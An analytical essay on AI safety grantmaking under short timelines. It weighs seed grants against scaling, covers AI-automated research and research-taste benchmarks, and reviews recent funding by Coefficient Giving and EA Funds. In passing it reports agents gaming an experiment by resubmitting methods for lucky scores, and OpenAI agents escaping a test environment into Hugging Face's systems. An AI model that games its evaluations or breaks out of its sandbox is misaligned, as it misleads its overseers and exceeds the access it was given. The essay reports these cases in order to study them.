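Experiments take up only part of a round. Suppose a one-year round consists of three months to find a team and plan the work, six months of experiments, and three months to interpret the results and decide on the next grant. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast, the round still takes 6.6 months. A funder with two years left can then complete three rounds instead of two, and the break-even rate rises from 0.556 to 0.591. Even instant experiments would allow only four rounds.

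Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if the rest of a job is a strict bottleneck. A comment on his post describes a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

The deadline may also arrive sooner, because AI companies can use the same agents to build their next models. Suppose transformative AI would be four years away at the present pace, which allows four one-year rounds. AI then doubles the pace of the companies' research, so only two years are left. It also makes safety experiments ten times as fast, and the funder now has time for three rounds. If its proven direction succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the funder should switch from exploring to scaling, despite the faster experiments. To keep four rounds, the whole cycle of funding, testing and deciding would have to speed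 up as much as the companies' research does.

Nobody knows whether automation will speed up capabilities more than safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the available data come mainly from tests of what AI can do, and may not be enough to tell. Chen and colleagues think alignment research could fall behind because its feedback is harder to get. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so a single test of a new training method could require many long runs.

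The evidence on whether AI has sped up AI companies' own research is mixed. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI had automated some parts of the company's AI research by October, but people were still involved and the overall process was not significantly faster.

The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. He said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, with four released in five weeks (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Both statements could be true if AI improved many steps without making the whole process much faster, or if the speed-up came after the October assessment. An executive promoting new models also has reason to overstate the effect. The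 October report is better evidence because it addresses the overall pace directly, but it covers only one company at one time. METR's assessment of Anthropic that month, as Lifland and colleagues summarised it, pointed to a considerable speed-up there.

### Research that people start and AI finishes

Vladimir_Nesov argues that AI could continue long-range research that people leave unfinished. Each partly developed agenda gives AI systems another direction they could pursue, and gives people better grounds for choosing among directions and writing useful instructions. This argument doesn't depend on fitting in more rounds, and since AI would finish the work, he thinks it holds even for someone who gives almost no weight to long timelines.

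The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence that AI researchers depend on what people have already written. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on the same earlier technique, and for power seeking, 95 per cent used one family of training methods. Without an initial literature review, the agents in the sycophancy task achieved 21 per cent of the possible improvement, down from 29 per cent. That result comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive. But agents that follow the dominant literature so closely seem unlikely to take up a direction that almost nothing has been written about.

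They benefited much less from being told where to start. Chen and colleagues began 30 runs with an idea from one of the human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Both groups read the same literature, so human research may still have helped them. But the result suggests that an unfinished agenda adds little where agents can try many methods and measure which works best. Agent foundations, Vladimir_Nesov's main example, has no score for comparing methods in this way.

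Somebody with enough computing power also has to pursue the agenda. Nikola Jurkovic, who raised this objection, concluded that researchers should try to make their agendas credible to the leaders of AI companies and prepare to supervise AI agents themselves. Another commenter thought company leaders would matter little, because outside researchers could use the models as long as one leading company sold access. Others replied that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or restrict access to models that would be dangerous if misused. If progress accelerates, even a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with much weaker models. A funder that supports early work on an agenda for AI to finish may also have to pay for computing power, or secure access to it, well before the agenda is ready.

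Charbel-Raphaël says short timelines make theoretical research about ten times less useful, though he offers no calculation for the figure. If he is right, a theoretical agenda would still be the best choice only if it was originally more than ten times as good as the alternatives. He also suspects motivated reasoning, since the argument gives people who already do long-range research a reason to carry on.

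He also raises the possibility of harm. If an agenda is fundamentally mistaken, AI researchers could develop the mistake further, so it might be better to give them less but higher-quality guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. Another commenter objects that the AI systems may be misaligned and that their safety research is unlikely to catch up with capabilities research. In that case, a better starting point might not help, because the people in charge couldn't trust the finished work.

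These objections affect what a seed grant should pay for. A grant that ends with a clear statement of the problem and a way to check proposed solutions is more useful for a handover than one that ends with a long list of half-developed ideas. Data that take years to collect are also worth funding. One commenter gives the example of ageing research, where AI could analyse measurements quickly but couldn't go back and take the ones that nobody took.

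Engineering is a poor candidate for funding now, and Jurkovic suggests postponing engineering-heavy projects until AI makes them cheap. Suppose such a project would cost 40 per cent less next year, and there is a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives before then. If the funder waits, the same money will pay for 1.67 times as much work, but there is only an 80 per cent chance that the project can still start in time, so the funder gets 1.33 times as much work on average. In general, waiting a year is better if the percentage fall in cost is larger than the chance that transformative AI arrives during that year, provided the results would be just as useful a year later.

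### Does human research add or multiply?

The value of doing research now also depends on how it combines with later work by AI. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI do it. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge research done by AI, so how much useful work they get out of AI depends on how well they understand the problem.

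Suppose people contribute 10 units of research and AI contributes 90. In the additive model, one more unit of human research raises the total from 100 to 101, or by 1 per cent. In the multiplicative model, raising human understanding from 10 units to 11 raises total output by 10 per cent.

A funder who accepts the additive model has little reason to seed research that AI will soon be able to do. Such a funder would do better to prepare for "crunch time", the period when AI does most of the work, or to delay the deadline until then. Under the multiplicative model, seeding is much more valuable, especially for ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI won't make obsolete. But part of the benefit comes from what researchers learn, and the funder loses that part if the researchers leave the field before AI can help them.

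A multiplier can also be negative. One reader found language models useful only on questions he could almost answer himself, because on those he could spot the convincing wrong answers that usually came first. A supervisor who can't spot them may get worse results from more AI labour, which is similar to Charbel-Raphaël's worry about flawed agendas.

In the same discussion, a commenter doubted that a lack of knowledgeable supervisors would hold research back for long. He thought the bigger problem would be that people can't safely use the most capable models. He preferred to work on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, because he thought it would help every research agenda instead of one. The essay's author replied that nobody can measure how much a given method reduces the chance of catastrophe without the kind of fundamental research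 the commenter wanted to postpone.

The same commenter would also work now on problems that AI will do little to speed up, such as very conceptual research and policy, and on problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones AI can speed up. His example of the second kind is the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work. Such work is close to what Vladimir_Nesov recommends, but it has a clearer end point, because a funder can ask whether the problem is ready for AI to take over.

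### Who chooses what to try?

If AI judges research directions as well as people do, human understanding no longer multiplies the output of AI research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI's judgement on 92 pairs of proposals for empirical safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four experienced researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

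The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the choice 77 per cent of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, guessing will often score anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, so these results can't be used to rank the models. They do show that progress on other tasks hasn't obviously improved this kind of judgement.

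The human figure also needs caution because, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *TASTE*, the researchers had talked to each other and the models hadn't. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, and judgements made with weak or medium confidence stayed near chance even afterwards. They also spent less than an hour on each judgement. A funder that relies on one reviewer's quick opinion may therefore be choosing almost at random, and could improve its choices by having reviewers discuss proposals first.

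*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI can come up with good research directions. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compares with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks as people but seldom the same concrete approaches. Similarity to human work is a questionable measure of an idea's quality, since an original proposal would score poorly. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI's lower, especially on expected success, and gave the worst ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. Those ratings are predictions and could be wrong, but they are evidence against the hope that AI is already producing good directions that people have overlooked.

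Generating more proposals doesn't easily make up for weak judgement. Suppose the quality of proposals and the errors in judging them both follow a bell curve, and treat the two agreement figures as the chance of picking the better of two random proposals. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time would then need to choose from about 100 proposals to do as well, on average, as a judge who is right 77 per cent of the time and chooses from four. The benchmark's pairs were easier to judge than random ones, so these numbers are only illustrative.

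This weakness in judgement matters much less when a good benchmark exists. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues didn't have to know which of 150 methods was best, because they could try them all and read the scores. AI systems that can easily run many experiments but have weak judgement are therefore better suited to problems with measurable outcomes. In conceptual research, they could make just as many attempts, but someone would still have to decide which of the resulting documents were right.

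Choosing wrongly could do more harm than choosing nothing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could fail even without deliberate sabotage by the AI. On tasks that are hard to supervise, its results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company could then release a dangerous model believing it was safe.

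Benchmarks reduce this risk without removing it. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against only one benchmark didn't generalise. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a lucky score. And an agent can't work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure. A funder could therefore explore by paying people to turn a vague safety problem into several good tests, and then let agents search for solutions.

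Where tests of progress on a problem already exist, further grants for human researchers may add little, because AI agents can search for solutions at a few dollars an hour and AI companies have their own reasons to run such agents. A funder can use agents to explore measurable problems quickly, even with little time left. For problems without good measures, it still needs people whose judgement it trusts, and each round of research takes about as long as before.

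## What funders did as their timelines shortened

The largest AI safety funder responded to shorter timelines by spending far more. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

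The head of the foundation's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gave two reasons. Many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, and her own timelines had shortened because of progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of AI. The foundation also expected a wave of new donors, and believed that money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years. She was uncertain about the forecasts, but thought most of the foundation's work would be worth doing even if timelines turned out to be long.

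One team at Coefficient Giving plans specifically for short timelines. It looks for new projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon, and helps start them, according to the staff profile *Claire Zabel*. The foundation's other AI teams each cover a topic and hedge across a range of dates. Ord would like people in the field to specialise in different horizons, and Coefficient Giving does something similar within one foundation.

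### Scaling and seeding at the same time

The September statement includes four large AI grants as examples.

| Grantee | Amount | Organisation | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Existing | More of its research on AI control and related topics |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Existing | More benchmarks and data on AI progress, plus new programmes on the economics of AI |
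| Resolution | $160 million | New | Alignment research that its founders had already begun elsewhere |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | New | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

Redwood and Epoch are clear cases of scaling. Epoch's grant is more than double what the foundation had given it over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity.

Resolution is harder to classify because the organisation is new but its people and much of its research are not. Resolution said at its launch that its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Its main bet is that AI systems can now do a useful share of alignment theory. The very large grant is partly a test, because Resolution said when announcing it that the work would either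 bring it closer to alignment methods that deserve high confidence or produce evidence of why alignment is hard.

About a third of the money, $52 million, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. This condition protects the funder if Resolution can't grow fast enough to use the money, but gives less protection if Resolution grows as planned and its research turns out to be unpromising.

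Tsimerman, a mathematician who has won the Fields Medal, would bring people into the field who might have quite different ideas, so his institute is the closest of the four to exploration. Of the roughly $308 million in the table, 55 per cent went to new organisations, but only 3 per cent went to people new to the field. Coefficient Giving picked these grants to illustrate its growth, so they aren't a representative sample. The statement has no breakdown of the whole budget into new and established work.

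Because the budget almost tripled between 2025 and 2026, spending on new work could have fallen only if its share of the budget shrank by nearly two thirds. If the share had dropped from 30 per cent to 20 per cent, for example, spending on new work would have risen from about $105 million to $200 million.

A funder can therefore accept that short timelines weaken the case for exploring and still explore more than before. In the earlier pilot example, the best number of pilots was four when the funder could later support 100 projects. Suppose a nearer deadline halves the time for scaling, but the funder also triples its yearly budget. It can then support 150 projects, and the best number of pilots rises to six. The bandit model omits this possibility because the player makes one choice per round regardless of budget.

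It's also hard to say how much of the change was due to timelines. The expected donors would have been a reason to expand even if forecasts hadn't changed, and the success of AI companies both shortened timelines and created the new fortunes. Even if timelines explained all of the change, a funder's decision to spend $1 billion is only evidence of what it believes, since the results of these grants aren't known yet. Large funders also make mistakes. One commenter on the foundation's May 2026 hiring post thought its old grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

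### Founders for gaps that the funder has already found

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find people who could start ambitious AI safety organisations. According to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, the programme uses a public call, talent scouts, a reward for referring successful founders, direct outreach, and pitch days and workshops with other organisations. The document argues that, until recently, AI had almost nothing comparable to aviation's accident investigators, medicine's trial regulators or finance's independent auditors.

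Coefficient Giving had already noticed the shortage of projects by late 2025. It wrote in a recruiting post then that most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI perhaps had no significant project behind them, mainly because nobody promising had applied to do them. Its examples included policy work in neglected countries, security software for AI companies, tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use, and technology for checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty.

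Looking for founders to fill such gaps makes sense when the deadline is near, because waiting for the right application could use up most of the time left. But as with the scorecard of AI companies, the funder has already decided that the work is worth doing. The funder may learn whether a particular founder can do it, but much less about ideas that weren't on its list.

Coefficient Giving also closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time creating organisations, although it would have liked to do both. An open call can bring in projects that the funder would never have thought to request. EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, gives this reason for accepting open applications, and expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to such projects. Closing an open call can therefore make a funder less likely to discover that its priorities are wrong,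 even if it creates more organisations.

Some funders still run open calls. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safer. Astralis and its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, expected to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and to make final decisions within eight weeks. The funders chose the topic but largely let applicants choose the projects.

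### How a shortage of grantmakers favours large grants

Coefficient Giving closed its open call because it was short of staff. Someone has to investigate each grant, and by a rough estimate from March 2026, only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide did this for AI safety. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $17 million to $33 million of it.

A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The foundation often hires fewer people than it planned to, and says that the money a missing grantmaker would have directed usually goes unspent for another year. At an annual hazard rate of 20 per cent, that delay reduces the money's expected value by a fifth.

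A grantmaker can direct $30 million by making three grants of $10 million. At $43,000 each, it would need to make about 700 grants, or roughly three every working day for a year. A large grant takes longer to investigate, but far less than 200 times as long. A foundation that is short of staff but not money therefore has good reason to make large grants, even if it believes that some small ones would do more good per dollar.

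Large grants mostly go to established organisations, because few others have the staff to spend them. A new organisation can also receive one if its founders are well known in the field, as Resolution did. An unknown applicant with an unusual idea and a $40,000 budget is at the greatest disadvantage, whatever the funder thinks of the idea.

Coefficient Giving has tried to use its staff's time more efficiently. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation, while Resolution's took six weeks. Faster decisions leave more time for the work and could add a round before the deadline. But quick judgements by one person may be unreliable, as the experiment by Baig and colleagues suggested. Speed is probably safest for renewals, where the funder already knows the team, and riskiest for unfamiliar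 ideas.

A commenter on the hiring post doubted that the shortage was so hard to solve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires experienced people from the field as temporary grantmakers, who grant millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation, and the commenter asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this worked. Muehlhauser replied that most of his team's new staff time would go into developing strategy and creating organisations rather than answering applications. He also knew things about some of the fund's grantees that made him pessimistic about them, and he wondered whether its grantmakers would have chosen differently with more time.

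In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund, a long-standing source of small grants, argues instead that the main problem is the field's limited ability to notice underrated considerations and act on them. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they rarely develop the deep understanding needed to back promising ideas that others overlook. If he is right, hiring more grantmakers would do more to speed up the scaling of established work than to improve exploration.

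### Small grants after the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000. According to EA Funds, many organisations and researchers received their first funding from it. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed about ten times the fund's total.

When the fund closed in 2026, its outgoing head gave reasons other than a retreat from exploration as timelines shortened. He said that he and his colleagues had work they thought more valuable, and that many newer funders now make similar grants. The grants he was most excited about were also often legally complicated for the charity that housed the fund, for example because they went to individuals or for-profit companies.

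About a quarter of the remaining balance, or $0.9 million, went to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a new full-time team, accepts applications at any time, and practices hits-based giving. EA Funds expects its grants to typically be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000.

Under that policy, a seed grant of about $1 million would pay for about seven grants of $150,000, compared with about 23 of the old fund's average size. If one grant in 20 leads to something important, regardless of the grant's size, the chance of at least one such success is about 30 per cent with seven grants and 70 per cent with 23. The new fund is trying to raise several times that seed grant.

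The other three quarters of the balance, about $2.8 million, went to existing applicants and other long-term projects, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Donors there can rely on evaluators and split the cost of projects they both want to support. The platform expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and planned further rounds about every three months. If those are as large, it will distribute more in a year than the Long-Term Future Fund did in nine years. So small, early projects may well have more money available to them despite the fund's closure. But funders won't necessarily learn much from one round before the next, since a project that receives money in November will seldom have much to show by February.

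The change of funds has delayed some donations. Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors, used to pass money for reducing catastrophic risks to the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund at Longview Philanthropy, which is also closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organisation can't rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge a new one with a different team. Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators in 2026, and only one, which works on nuclear weapons policy, was ready. It will therefore hold much of the money it receives from October onwards until it has done more evaluations in early 2027.

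This is also exploration, because the organisation is giving up time to learn which grantmakers are good. At a hazard rate of 20 per cent a year, a six-month delay reduces the money's expected value by about 11 per cent. That is reasonable if the evaluations lead to a clearly better choice than an informed donor would have made without them.

### Building organisations before the money arrives

Coefficient Giving and EA Funds both justify seeding new organisations partly as a way to increase absorptive capacity, the amount of money a field's organisations can use well in a given time. If donations are about to grow much faster than existing organisations can, somebody has to found new ones in advance, or the new money will go unspent or fund poor projects.

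The most influential estimate of the coming money is from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, who published the essay *The third wave of American philanthropy* in May 2026. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), she calculated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees had about $370 billion in combined philanthropic assets, and that paying out 10 per cent a year would add about $37 billion to annual giving. The figure could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors gave a larger share each year. Ransohoff expected much of the early spending to go to making the transition to advanced AI go well, and argued that the next 12 to 18 months would largely determine whether enough organisations would exist in time. Counted from May 2026, that period ends between May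 and November 2027.

If a tenth of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year. Suppose it can now use $1 billion a year well. Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organisations could expand the field by 78 per cent a year. At that pace, the field would need more than two years to absorb the new money, so under these assumptions it needs more organisations.

Ransohoff's estimate could be much too high. A participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that in earlier waves of American wealth, even rich people tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent of their assets a year. At that rate, the same assets would yield $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year for all causes. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get at most $560 million, which existing organisations could probably absorb within a year or so. The same participant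 thought the estimate could also be far too low.

An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that AI donors don't need new organisations, because 1.8 million American nonprofits already put about $600 billion a year to use. This argument is good if the money is meant for job training or food banks, but it has little bearing on AI safety, since hardly any of those nonprofits could investigate how an AI system escaped its developer's control.

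Such an investigation took place in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At OpenAI's request, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at its offices investigating. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving had given Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025. The time between the breach and the investigation was too short to found a new organisation, staff it and earn trust for it.

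Building organisations can take much longer than Ransohoff's 18 months. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Its first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 it was running several groups a year of around 100 people each, and reported that more than 80 per cent of its alumni worked full time in AI safety and security. The example supports small speculative grants, although funders are more likely to remember the grants that succeeded. But MATS took about seven years to reach this size, and at a hazard rate of 20 per cent a year, a similar project funded today would have only a 21 per cent chance of getting seven years before transformative AI. New organisations now have to grow much faster than MATS did, which is one reason to give them more money at the start.

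### If the money comes late, or AI comes first

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, but most of the promised donations can't follow immediately. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their holdings, worth about $112 billion at the initial share price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares into a charitable fund but hasn't announced when distributions will start. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum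 annual payout.

The amounts are also unstable. Canelakes calculates that a four-day fall in the share price cut the value of Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, from $156 billion to $144 billion. That loss is about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. The founders haven't decided which causes to fund.

The best use of a grant can depend on how soon transformative AI is likely to arrive. Suppose $10 million pays for 10 units of safety work if an existing team spends it. If the funder uses it to found new organisations instead, it pays for only 4 units, but those organisations will produce another 12 if large new donations arrive while there is still time to use them. Founding organisations is the better choice if the chance of the donations arriving in time is above 50 per cent. Now suppose the donations have a 70 per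 cent chance of arriving within two years. If the hazard rate for transformative AI is 10 per cent a year, the chance that they do so before it arrives is 57 per cent, and the funder should found the new organisations. If the hazard rate is 20 per cent, the chance is 45 per cent, and the funder should support the existing team.

Shorter timelines can therefore weaken the argument from absorptive capacity, even though people often present the two together. If the new money is less likely to be used in time, funders have to judge a new organisation more by what it can do with its first grant. This favours organisations that are useful from the start, such as one that audits current AI models, over those that need a large second grant before they can do much.

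The arrival of money and the arrival of AI are related, because AI companies are worth most when investors expect rapid progress, but the calculation treats them as unrelated. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the donations have a 90 per cent chance of arriving, but transformative AI comes within two years. With slow progress, transformative AI takes ten more years, but the donations have only a 30 per cent chance of arriving. The overall chance of receiving the donations is 60 per cent, but the chance of receiving them and having more than two years to spend them is only 15 per cent, half of what it would be if the two were unrelated.

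In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said an AI model had estimated 10 per cent, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspected that existing safety funders such as Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work, also had much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could reduce funding from existing and new donors at the same time.

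TNW's concern is that the budget for examining AI would then shrink just as the need for scrutiny grew. A commenter on Chen's questions was less concerned, because money for AI safety might be worth much less if AI had stalled. If a crash comes because progress has slowed, funders will have less money but more rounds to learn how to use it, and cheap pilots will look better than expensive scaling. But if a company loses its value while AI keeps advancing, safety funders will lose the money without gaining any time. Chen suggests this could happen if a government shut the company down in favour of a competitor.
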